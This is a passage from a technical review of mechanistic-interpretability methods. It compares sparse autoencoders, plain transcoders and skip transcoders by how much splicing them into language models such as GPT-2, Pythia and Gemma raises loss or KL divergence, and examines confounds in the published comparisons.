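Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y (its slope), and H is the Hessian (its curvature). If e joins the errors at all tokens into one long vector, H also captures how errors at different tokens reinforce or cancel each other. FVU depends only on eᵀe, which weights every direction equally.

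Suppose y has two coordinates, with g = 0 and H = diag(2, 0.02). A substitute with a squared error of 0.1, all in the first coordinate, raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. A second substitute with a squared error of 1.0, all in the second coordinate, has ten times the FVU but raises the loss by only ½ × 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.01, a tenth as much.

Sparsity and squared error together do not determine which reconstruction is better either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds two reconstructions with the same decoder, L0 and squared error, each of which preserves a coordinate that the other distorts. Which one is better depends on which coordinate the later computation uses.

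At a single position g is rarely zero, because the loss would fall if the model gave more probability to the token that came next. But the substitute computes e before that token is known. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the slopes for the different possible next tokens average to zero, and only the curvature term remains. KL has no first-order term at all, since it is at its minimum when e = 0. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the approximation

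KL ≈ ½eᵀGe, with G = JᵀFJ

for a small change e to the residual stream. J describes how the model's final vector responds to e, and F describes how the prediction responds to that final vector. They measured G in GPT-2 small and found it very uneven across directions. One reason is that a typical prediction concentrates on a few plausible tokens, so only a few directions in the final vector change it much.

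G is zero in some directions, and small errors there don't affect the output to this order. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that SAE training doesn't account for this structure, because it minimises ordinary squared distance. Transcoder training doesn't account for it either when its loss is the squared error in y.

FVU can be especially misleading when most of the variance lies along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduced almost perfectly. They left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The paper also trained SAEs with that direction removed from the input and added back exactly afterwards. Across the models tested,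 this reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44% at the same sparsity. Early MLP layers produce the extreme values behind this direction, so transcoders and MLP-output SAEs at those layers could also have misleadingly low FVUs.

The two kinds of metric agree when the networks being compared are more alike. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, both delta loss and KL followed a power law in normalized error. But the curve depended on the sparsity method. At equal error on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs had a lower delta loss than the other types. So FVU is a fair guide to damage within one family of networks, but a weaker one between families, such as transcoders and SAEs.

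### The same FVU at different sites

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found that FVU in Gemma 3 was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Gemma 2.

The expansion adds precision to Lieberum and colleagues' explanation that one layer writes only a small part of the residual stream. An error in the MLP's output and an error in the residual stream just after the block enter the computation at the same point, so the same g and H apply to both. In the earlier illustration, the squared error was 20 for the residual stream and 0.8 for the MLP output. The curvature term is therefore 25 times larger for the residual stream if the curvature is the same along both errors' directions.

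A transcoder and an MLP-output SAE at the same layer replace the same vector, so their delta losses are directly comparable.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

If direction matters this much, an SAE's errors might be more or less harmful than their size suggests. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens, replacing each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the activation. For residual-stream SAEs, the reconstructions gave a KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random vectors did, depending on the layer, and a mean rise in loss 2 to 4 times as high. For attention SAEs, the ratio for KL was between 0.9 and 1.7.

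Gurnee ruled out shrinkage as a simple cause, because rescaling the original vector to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect on KL. Gurnee also ruled out a build-up of similar errors across many tokens, because replacing the activation at only one position still left a more than twofold gap at that token. Individual results varied widely, with many reconstructions about as harmful as a random vector at the same distance and many others much worse.

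Gurnee suggested another possible cause, which is that a random vector mostly falls in directions that the model doesn't use. The SAE's errors then need not be unusual to do more damage than random ones. To illustrate this with the expansion, suppose that H has curvature 2 in ten directions of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream and 0.02 in the other 758. A random error of length 1 has on average 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length in the ten sensitive directions, and the resulting damage is about 0.023. If an error of the same length has 5% of its squared length there, the damage is 0.060, or 2.6 times as much.

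Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested the idea with more realistic noise in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They reproduced Gurnee's gap with uniformly random directions, then tried two other kinds of error at the same distance. The first pointed along the difference between two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the second along the difference between two real activations from other texts. Both kinds brought KL much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the match was nearly exact for SAEs of several sparsities. At other layers, the SAE errors were sometimes more harmful than the realistic noise and sometimes less.

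This explains most of Gurnee's result. SAE errors do more damage than uniform noise because they lie in directions where real activations vary, and changes in those directions affect the output more. But an error about as harmful as realistic noise of the same size is still harmful, and the differences between layers remain unexplained.

A commenter on Gurnee's post offered an explanation more favourable to SAEs. In this account, later layers respond to a limited set of feature directions and filter out small disturbances in them. A random vector is almost perpendicular to all those directions, so it disturbs each one only slightly and is filtered out. If an SAE has learned the true directions but activates them slightly wrongly, its error is concentrated in a few of them and gets through. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then always be among the most harmful at a given distance from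 the original activation, whereas their effects vary widely. Another commenter suggested that the SAE leaves out some features.

The idea of a filter has some independent support. Apollo Research's *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* found that disturbing real activations barely changed GPT-2's output until the disturbance passed a certain size. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened SAE error vectors step by step, KL also stayed flat at first, then rose roughly linearly. A quadratic curve fitted near zero error can't predict the damage beyond that flat stretch. Halving a substitute's error might remove nearly all of the damage or only about half, depending on where on the curve the error starts, so researchers still have to splice the substitute in and measure the damage.

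## Do transcoders preserve the model's loss better than sparse autoencoders?

Three studies have spliced transcoders and MLP-output SAEs into language models one layer at a time and compared the rise in loss, with conflicting results. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, while Lieberum and colleagues found that they did worse. Paulo and colleagues also found that plain transcoders did worse, though they tabulated results for these on only one model. Their skip transcoders did better than SAEs on all four models in their main results.

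The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the ranking:

| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B | Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B |
| Sparsity method | ReLU with L1 penalty | JumpReLU with L0 penalty | TopK |
| Latents | 24,576 to 65,536 | 16,384 | 32,768 to 131,072 |
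| Training tokens | 60 million | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Evaluation tokens | 3.2 million | 2.1 million | 0.5 million |
| Plain transcoder against SAE | Equal or better | Worse | Worse on Pythia-160M |

### Transcoders ahead on GPT-2 and Pythia

Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the same random seed, so every network saw the same data in the same order. Each network had 32 times as many latents as the model's residual stream has dimensions. They then spliced each one into the model and measured the model's loss on passages of 128 tokens, with the intact model and mean ablation as reference points.

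An L1 penalty doesn't fix L0 in advance, so the researchers trained several SAEs and several transcoders with different penalties. They plotted each network's loss against its L0 and compared the SAEs' curve with the transcoders'. On all three models, the transcoders' curve was level with the SAEs' or better, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models.

The paper presents these results as curves. It also prints one pair of losses, which is not the main result. At layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a transcoder with 44.04 active latents per token gave a loss of 3.35, and an SAE with 47.85 gave 3.36. This SAE reconstructs the MLP's input, and the researchers chose the pair because the two networks were close enough in sparsity and loss for a fair comparison of how readable their latents were.

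A more serious problem is the learning rate. Dunefsky and colleagues chose it by a search on transcoders and then, because they had limited compute, used the same value for the SAEs. To see how this can decide a comparison, suppose the two kinds of network gave these delta losses at two learning rates (illustrative numbers):

| Learning rate | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.050 | 0.045 |
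| High | 0.040 | 0.055 |

Tuning the learning rate on transcoders leads to the low rate, at which the transcoder beats the SAE by 0.045 to 0.050. If each network used its own best rate, the SAE would win by 0.040 to 0.045. Dunefsky and colleagues did tune the L1 penalty separately, but they acknowledge that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead.

The training runs were also short. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest SAEs on about 67 times as many tokens. After a short run at a low learning rate, the network that learns faster may score better, even if the other would eventually overtake it. Dunefsky and colleagues also did not use resampling, which was then a common way to restart latents that had stopped firing. If more latents died in the SAEs than in the transcoders, the SAEs had a smaller working dictionary than their nominal size.

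Dunefsky and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that transcoders are approximately as unfaithful to the model as SAEs, measured by loss. Their evidence fits this description better than the claim that transcoders outperform SAEs.

### SAEs ahead on Gemma 2 2B

Lieberum and colleagues trained one suite of transcoders, on the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. At equal L0, these transcoders raised the model's loss more than the MLP-output SAEs did, at layers throughout the model. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists the released layer-8 transcoder as a JumpReLU network with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 52.

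Lieberum and colleagues noted that this reversed the trend on GPT-2 small and offered four possible reasons, which they did not test:

- Transcoders may cope less well than SAEs with larger models or newer architectures, such as Gemma 2's gated MLPs.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- There may be an error in their own transcoder code or in Dunefsky and colleagues' SAE code.
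- Other details of training may have helped SAEs more than transcoders.

Paulo and colleagues' experiments, published the following year, bear on several of these.

### Plain transcoders behind, skip transcoders ahead

Paulo and colleagues trained all their networks with one recipe. They used TopK, with the same k for every network in a comparison. The training text was the Pile for the Pythia models and RedPajama v2 for the others. They evaluated on OpenWebText, using the SAEBench code, and reported the percentage increase in cross-entropy loss:

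| Model | Latents | k | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | not reported | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | not reported | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | not reported | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder has the lowest increase in every row. Its advantage over the SAE ranges from 12% less damage on Pythia-410M to 67% less on Gemma 2 2B. (It also has a dense linear path that L0 doesn't count, so equal k does not make the two networks equally simple.)

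The plain transcoder does worse than the SAE in both rows that include it. The increase in loss is 12% larger with 32 active latents and 85% larger with 64. The paper's appendix shows that in Pythia-160M, from layer 2 to layer 10, the plain transcoders explained less of the variance in the MLP's output than the SAEs did and also raised the loss more. Since their predictions were less accurate overall, the higher loss is not due only to small errors in sensitive directions.

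On these figures, only skip transcoders preserve more of the model's behaviour than SAEs do. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* makes this claim about transcoders in general in its closing discussion.

### Why would more latents make a transcoder worse?

When k doubles from 32 to 64, damage falls by 28% for the SAE and 19% for the skip transcoder, but rises by 19% for the plain transcoder. This increase needs an explanation, because a network that can use twice as many latents on each token should normally approximate y better.

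The size of the evaluation set is unlikely to explain the rise from 1.23% to 1.46%. If the change in loss from a splice has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across tokens, its average over 500,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.0004 nats. With an intact loss of 3 nats, the rise is 0.007 nats, about 16 times the standard error. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but their correlation would have to be extreme to produce a gap of that size.

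Variation between training runs is more plausible. The table gives one number per setting and no error bars, so we can't tell how much a run with another seed would differ. Dead latents could also be the cause. Gao and colleagues' TopK recipe includes an auxiliary loss that revives latents that have stopped firing, and Paulo and colleagues left it out. If many latents died in the k = 64 transcoder, it would have had fewer working latents than the k = 32 one. Or training may have gone as intended and squared error did fall, but the remaining error lay in directions that affect later layers more.

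Whatever the cause, the k = 64 row is poor evidence of how far behind plain transcoders are. If the run failed, the 85% figure mostly reflects the failure. The k = 32 row looks more reliable, but it comes from the same recipe. Its gap is also only 0.13 percentage points, smaller than the unexplained 0.23-point rise between the two transcoders.

### Rounding in the Llama and Gemma figures

The results for the two largest models have a different problem. All the Llama and Gemma loss increases in the paper, including those in the appendix, fall on steps of about half a percentage point. This looks like rounding from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that researchers often use to run language models quickly. Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/64 (about 0.0156).

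Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of SAEBench results for a residual-stream SAE, gives Gemma 2 2B's intact loss as 2.94. The nearest bfloat16 value is 188/64 = 2.9375. One bfloat16 step up from that value is an increase of 1/188, or 0.53%, and three steps are an increase of 1.60%. These increases exactly match the figures for the skip transcoder and the SAE, respectively. The Llama figures also match increases of two and three steps from an intact loss of 3.125.

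If the code rounded each average loss only once, at the end, each spliced loss could be off by up to half a step. On Gemma, where the two networks are two steps apart, the true gap would be between one and three steps, or 0.016 to 0.047 nats. The skip transcoder would still preserve the loss better, but the true reduction in damage could be quite different from 67%. On Llama, where the networks are one step apart, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.031 nats. Rounding earlier in the calculation could make the errors larger.

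In the appendix, the SAE and the skip transcoder also tie at layers 2, 12 and 14 of Llama. On this reading, a tie means only that the two losses are within one step of each other, so either network could be slightly better.

The Pythia figures are more precise. On Pythia-160M, the skip transcoder leads by 0.37 percentage points at k = 32 and 0.20 at k = 64, but on Pythia-410M it leads by only 0.06.

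### What the "Pareto" claim combines

Paulo and colleagues' main claim is that skip transcoders "Pareto-dominate" SAEs, meaning that they are at least as good on both loss increase and an automated interpretability score, and better on at least one of the two.

To get that score, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes an explanation of a latent from examples of text that activate it. The same model then uses the explanation in two tests. In detection, it judges whether a new piece of text activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the average accuracy on the two tests, over about 500 latents per network. For Pythia-160M, the table's figures give:

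| Network | k | Loss increase | Average of fuzzing and detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 32 | 1.10% | 72.4 |
| SAE | 64 | 0.79% | 69.5 |
| Transcoder | 32 | 1.23% | 82.1 |
| Transcoder | 64 | 1.46% | 80.6 |
| Skip transcoder | 32 | 0.73% | 83.7 |
| Skip transcoder | 64 | 0.59% | 84.0 |

Each skip transcoder has a lower loss increase and a higher score than either SAE. Paulo and colleagues report the same result for eight combinations of dictionary size and k, covering three sizes from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain it.

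Both plain transcoders raise the loss more than the SAEs do but have higher interpretability scores, so neither kind of network is better on both measures. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare the networks at equal loss. Lowering k makes an SAE more interpretable but increases the loss, so one could estimate how interpretable an SAE would be if it raised the loss as much as the transcoder does. Going from k = 64 to k = 32 adds 2.9 points to the SAE's interpretability score and 0.31 percentage points to its loss increase. If that trend continued up to the transcoder's loss increase of 1.23%, the SAE would score about 73.6, still well below the transcoder's 82.1.

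Interpretability scores favor plain transcoders over SAEs, but on these numbers SAEs preserve the model's predictions better. Only skip transcoders are a Pareto improvement over SAEs.

### Which explanations for the disagreement survive?

Model size alone is a weak explanation for the Gemma Scope result. Plain transcoders also did worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the transcoders' advantage, if anything, grew with model size up to 1.4 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, less than twice as many.

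Gating can't be the only reason plain transcoders do worse than SAEs, because Pythia's MLPs are not gated, but it could still contribute on Gemma. Paulo and colleagues' results on the gated MLPs of Llama and Gemma don't settle whether it does, because they tabulated only skip transcoders for those models. Those results do show that a transcoder with a linear skip path can match or beat an SAE on a gated MLP.

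Unlike GPT-2 and Pythia, Gemma 2 also applies a norm that rescales the MLP's output before the block adds it to the residual stream, and the transcoders have to predict the rescaled vector. Suppose the MLP writes a direction a on some tokens, and on others writes both a and an equally long perpendicular direction b. The norm gives the two outputs about the same length, so a has strength 1 when it appears alone and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 when it appears with b. An SAE latent for a can read this reduced strength directly from its input, but a transcoder latent for a has to compute it from x, which requires accounting for everything else the MLP will write. With many such directions, one weighted sum of x can't track the norm's divisor exactly. This would put transcoders at a disadvantage on Gemma 2 in particular, although nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

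The idea that JumpReLU in particular favours SAEs has less support, because Paulo and colleagues used TopK for all their models and the plain transcoder still preserved the loss less well than the SAE. All the newer sparsity methods may still help SAEs more than they help transcoders, while L1 holds SAEs back. Korznikov and colleagues found that the transcoder had lower error than the SAE with TopK and two of its variants, but this is only weak evidence against the broader idea, because their MLP already had the form of a transcoder.

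JumpReLU training can also go wrong for transcoders for reasons that have little to do with the activation function. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of up to about a million latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In their JumpReLU runs, the number of latents that fired barely grew with dictionary size and never reached 300,000. They suspect the starting weights, which depended on dictionary size. Their count covers only about 200,000 tokens, so it misses latents that fire very rarely, but a shortfall that large could easily lower a transcoder's ranking in a comparison. One would need the same count for SAEs trained in the same way to tell whether the transcoder would rank below them.

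A mismatch in targets between the Gemma Scope transcoders and SAEs can't explain the result. The Gemma Scope paper doesn't settle whether their targets were the same, but the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* now places the transcoders' target after the final norm, where the MLP-output SAEs also sit. Other errors in the code remain possible, but Paulo and colleagues, using separate code, also found that plain transcoders did worse than SAEs.

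Rerunning the Gemma comparison with an unmodified copy of Gemma 2 would overstate how much the transcoders increase the loss. Lieberum and colleagues moved the learned scale factors of the norm before the MLP into the MLP's weights, and trained the transcoders on the input without those factors. In an unmodified copy, each coordinate of a transcoder's input would have the wrong scale.

### Each side tuned for the winner

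Lieberum and colleagues' most convincing suggestion, though also their vaguest, is that other details of training explain the different results. In each paper, the method that came out ahead was the one used to develop the training setup: Dunefsky and colleagues chose their learning rate on transcoders, while Lieberum and colleagues built their recipe for SAEs and reused it for transcoders with few changes.

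One reused setting that could plausibly matter is the width of the window around each threshold that JumpReLU training uses to estimate gradients. Lieberum and colleagues chose this width by trying several values on SAEs at different layers and sites, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Too wide a window gives good sparsity but worse fidelity, and too narrow a window leaves the thresholds untrained.

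For the transcoders, the input and the target were both divided by the length of the input, which gives the input a length of 1. The length of the target then depends on the learned constants in the norm after the MLP. If those constants were all about 0.2, the target would have a length of about 0.2, and the latents, whose decoder directions have length 1, would be about a fifth as strong as in an SAE. The same window would then be five times as wide relative to the latents, and the transcoder would lose fidelity because the window's width was right for the SAE but not for it. Whether this happened, and at which layers, depends on the constants, which are in Gemma 2's published weights.

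The scaling also changes the balance between squared error and the sparsity penalty. This is less of a concern because trying a range of penalties and comparing networks at equal L0 corrects for it, though trying more penalties doesn't correct the window.

Paulo and colleagues avoided the window and the penalty by using TopK. But using the same training recipe doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the best learning rate and the number of dead latents may still differ between an SAE, a transcoder and a skip transcoder. This concern applies least to the skip transcoder, which was ahead of the SAE on all four models in the main results, although the two tied at three layers of Llama. The recipe could have disadvantaged SAEs enough to reverse all of these results, but it would have had to do so in four models from three different families.

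### What a matched comparison would need

Korznikov and colleagues come closest to a controlled design. They used identical training settings for both networks and ran three seeds for each of their alternative settings. But they compared reconstruction error in an unusual model, which is weak evidence about the loss of an ordinary one.

Gemma Scope 2, released by McDougall and colleagues, already contains the material for a better test. At four layers of each of the five Gemma 3 models, it has both MLP-output SAEs and transcoders at three dictionary sizes (about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 latents) and three target L0s (10, 50 and 150). This gives nine matched pairs per layer and 180 in all, and every transcoder comes with and without the skip connection. The training penalty pushes each network towards its target L0, so the pairs should need little adjustment for sparsity. McDougall and colleagues'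 own evaluation compares SAEs at different sites, and transcoders with and without the skip connection.

Splicing these pairs into the models on the same text could show whether the Gemma 2 result holds from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The released networks also include repeated runs with different seeds for one combination of size and L0, which would help estimate how much results vary between runs. Anyone running this test would need to compare the measured L0s as well as the targets, insert each network's output on the correct side of the norm, and average the losses in 32-bit precision, because gaps of 0.01 nats would disappear in bfloat16.

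If the SAEs preserved the loss better in this test, the difference could still be due to tuning, because the transcoders again used the window and learning rate of the original Gemma Scope SAEs. A better result for plain transcoders would be more informative, since they would have achieved it with settings chosen for SAEs.

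## What does a skip connection change in the scores?

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues' plain transcoder raised the loss more than the SAE did, while their skip transcoder raised it less. The two transcoders differ only in W_skip, a dense linear path from input to output that is not included in L0. How much of the skip transcoder's score comes from its latents therefore depends on how well a linear map alone predicts the MLP's output.

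### The rank argument

Near a given token's x, a plain transcoder keeps the same set A of active latents, and its output is

ŷ = b₂ + Σ_{i∈A} dᵢ(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i. The transcoder's Jacobian, which gives the response to a small change in x, is Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ. Each term has rank 1, so k active latents give a rank of at most k. Any small change in x that is perpendicular to all k encoder directions leaves ŷ unchanged.

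The Jacobian of an ungated MLP is W_out·diag(φ′(h))·W_in, where h is the vector of neuron inputs and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Its activation function has a nonzero slope almost everywhere, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that both weight matrices have full rank in all 12 layers. The MLP's Jacobian can therefore have rank 768, and a transcoder with 32 active latents has to approximate it with a matrix of rank at most 32.

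This limit reduces the variance explained more when the MLP's output is spread evenly over many directions. Suppose a layer is exactly linear and its output has equal, independent Gaussian variance in 1,000 directions. A transcoder that has one latent for each direction and sign, and keeps only the 32 largest active, explains only about 20% of the variance. If 32 fixed directions carried nearly all the variance, the same limit would barely reduce the variance explained.

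Real MLPs seem to lie between these extremes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of a Gemma 3 4B layer and its transcoder, which had about 47 active latents, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. If all 2,560 singular values of the MLP's Jacobian were equal, no rank-47 matrix could have a cosine similarity with it above √(47/2560) ≈ 0.14. So the MLP must be much more sensitive to some input directions than to others, but the transcoder's Jacobian is still far from the MLP's.

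With a skip connection, the Jacobian becomes W_skip + Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ, which can have full rank. The latents then only need to model how the MLP's local map differs from the fixed matrix W_skip. In the linear example above, W_skip reproduces the layer exactly with no latents.

A skip connection can also reduce the number of latents needed when the function has no linear trend. To compute y = |x| for a single number x, a plain transcoder needs one latent for positive x and another for negative x, so one of the two is active on every token. A skip transcoder can compute |x| as −x + 2·ReLU(x), where the skip supplies −x and a single latent supplies the rest. That latent is active half the time if x is symmetric around zero.

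SAEs have the same rank limit as plain transcoders, so the rank argument doesn't explain why SAEs beat them. Copying y exactly requires a full-rank map, which an SAE with k active latents approximates locally with a rank-k map.

### Gemma Scope 2 with and without skips

McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders and cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 3, with and without skip connections. In a cross-layer transcoder, each skip runs only from one MLP's input to its output, even though the latents can write to later layers. Their plots of FVU against L0 show a better trade-off with the skip for both kinds of network. They attribute this to the extra parameters and to the latents no longer having to model the linear part of the MLP.

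They also built attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the model's prediction on a particular prompt. On one prompt for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, they ranked the latents by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. The count was lower with the skip connection for both kinds of network.

That second result measures how compact a graph is. If a skip connection carries a signal straight through a layer, the latents that would have relayed it can disappear from the graph, which lowers the latent count even if the graph is no more accurate. The result also comes from a single prompt, which is little evidence about circuits in general.

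A lower FVU doesn't guarantee better predictions either. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models from the most active neurons of the original MLPs, with a trained linear map applied to their output. Adding a trained skip from the layer's input lowered FVU in every model and at every sparsity they tried, but did not lower KL. These replacement models use the original neurons, so learned latents may behave differently. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the skip did reduce the increase in loss.

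### How far does a linear map get on its own?

A skip transcoder with all its decoder directions set to zero is a linear map plus a constant. The best such map is the natural baseline, because the latents' contribution is only the improvement over it. For example, if the best linear map has an FVU of 0.40 and the skip transcoder has 0.20, the latents have removed half of the error that the linear map leaves. If the linear map has an FVU of 0.22 instead, they have removed only about a tenth.

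This baseline must be fitted separately. Switching off the latents of a trained skip transcoder is no substitute, because training may have produced a W_skip that works only together with them. In the |x| example, the skip is −x, but the best linear fit to |x| on symmetric data is a constant. If x is Gaussian, switching off the latent raises that skip transcoder's FVU from 0 to about 5.5.

Paulo and colleagues left the comparison with a linear fit to future work. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, supplies the effect on the loss for six models. Balogh fitted a least-squares linear map to each MLP and spliced it in, one layer at a time. The table gives the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, with the corresponding delta loss in brackets:

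| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Costliest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% (0.016 nats) | 12.3% (0.116 nats) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% (0.004 nats) | 3.7% (0.036 nats) |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% (0.083 nats) | 117.9% (0.779 nats) |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% (0.031 nats) | 28.6% (0.252 nats) |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% (0.071 nats) | 31.7% (0.275 nats) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% (0.019 nats) | 513.2% (1.813 nats) |

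A linear map is nearly enough to replace the MLP at some layers but performs very badly at others. At layer 5 of GPT-2 Large, using a linear map with no latents increases the loss by only 0.004 nats, so a skip transcoder could score very well there even if its latents were useless.

Paulo and colleagues also tested two of these models. The least harmful linear replacement raises the loss by about 2.2% on Pythia-160M and 0.9% on Pythia-410M. Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders with 32 active latents raise it by 0.73% and 0.43%, and their SAEs by 1.10% and 0.49%. The comparison is rough because the evaluation texts differ and the layers may too. But it suggests that the skip transcoder's advantage over the SAE on these models comes from the linear path and the latents together, since the linear path alone would have raised the loss more than the SAE did.

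Balogh's figures probably overstate the damage from the best possible linear map, especially for the larger models, because each fit used only 10,000 tokens. For Gaussian inputs and independent errors, a regression on that many tokens with 2,560 inputs, as in Pythia-2.8B's MLPs, has about 34% more squared error on new data than the best linear map. With Pythia-160M's 768 inputs, it has about 8% more.

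The increase in loss is also concentrated in a few tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by a median of 0.003 nats, but by 0.45 nats or more on the worst 5% of tokens. An ideal skip transcoder would use its latents mainly on those tokens, so JumpReLU, which lets the number of active latents vary by token, suits it better than a fixed k.

Published figures for the variance explained by a linear fit are less directly useful. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted linear maps to the updates that whole blocks add to the residual stream. The maps explained about 95% in GPT-2, but in Mistral 7B the share rose from 17% in the first block to 93% in the last. A block includes attention, which brings in information from other tokens that no function of the current token's vector can fully reproduce, so an MLP alone could be more linear than its block. But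 Salfati divides by the squared length of the update instead of its variance, so predicting the mean raises the score.

*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fitted linear regressions to the separate parts of GPT-2's blocks and found that replacing attention with these fits did less harm than replacing the MLPs.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, show how to calculate the best linear fit from the MLP's weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs, if those inputs are Gaussian. For an ungated MLP, the slope of the fit reduces to

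W = W_out·diag(E[φ′(h)])·W_in

which is the average of the MLP's Jacobians over all inputs. So in this case the linear baseline is the MLP's average local behaviour, and the latents have to model the departures from it. The method also covers gated MLPs. Belrose and Rigg measured FVU only on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and a language model's activations are not Gaussian, so an ordinary regression on real activations is the safer baseline.

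### A path that L0 does not count

A skip connection adds d² parameters, where d is the length of the residual stream vector. A transcoder with M latents already has about 2Md, so the skip increases the parameter count by a fraction of about d/(2M). Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, trained transcoders with and without the skip, using 32 latents per dimension, which makes the increase about 1.6%. For GPT-2 small, the count rises from 37.7 million to 38.4 million, and for Llama 3.2 3B, from 604 million to 614 million. The increase is larger when there are fewer latents per dimension. For a transcoder with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 3 27B, where d is 5,376, it is about 16%.

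Parameter counts understate the difference, because most latents are inactive on any token and the skip is always active. In GPT-2 small, 32 active latents have 49,152 weights in their encoder and decoder directions, while W_skip has 589,824, twelve times as many. W_skip can also be rewritten as ordinary latents, because any linear map is a sum of at most d rank-1 maps, and a pair of ReLU latents can represent each of these, with one latent for positive values and one for negative. One latent in each pair is active on almost every token. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so a skip transcoder with a reported L0 of 32 has an L0 of up to 800 by this count.

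That count is harsh, since the same matrix applies to every token and a researcher only has to study it once. A fairer way to compare plain and skip transcoders would be to count the extra latents the plain one needs to reach the same FVU, which is the horizontal distance between the two curves in a plot like McDougall and colleagues'.

Oldfield and colleagues' own design, the Mixture of Decoders, shows how far a dense path can distort such a plot. It computes a dense hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's, then uses a few active "experts" to rescale the coordinates of the output. At equal counts of active units, it preserved the loss better than plain and skip transcoders on all four models they tested. But the count includes only the experts, so with one expert active at constant strength, the design could copy an ungated MLP exactly and score an FVU of 0 at an L0 of 1, without making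 the MLP any easier to understand. In practice it learned many specialised experts and a shared one that performs a common transformation, which Oldfield and colleagues compare to the skip connection.

An SAE can't use a skip connection in the same way, because its input is also its target. A full linear skip with W_skip equal to the identity matrix would reproduce y perfectly with no latents. A skip transcoder doesn't have this problem because its input is x, and a linear map of x predicts y only to the extent that the MLP behaves linearly.

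A limited comparison could give both networks a skip of rank r. Taken alone, the SAE's best linear path would then reproduce the r directions of y with the most variance, and the transcoder's would give the best rank-r prediction of y from x. Delisle and Tan's SAEs, which left one dominant direction to an exact copy, in effect had a skip of rank 1. Comparing the networks at several values of r would separate the benefit of a dense path from the benefit of reading x. The skip transcoder's current lead over the SAE combines both benefits.

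### Can circuit analysis handle the linear part?

The argument for a skip connection is that MLPs behave partly linearly, so a dictionary that uses latents to imitate a linear map describes the layer badly. McDougall and colleagues argue that a learned matrix represents this linear behaviour more faithfully, for example when a layer rotates features that earlier layers computed. Paulo and colleagues add that linear skips are unlikely to interfere with circuit discovery, because existing methods can already include them.

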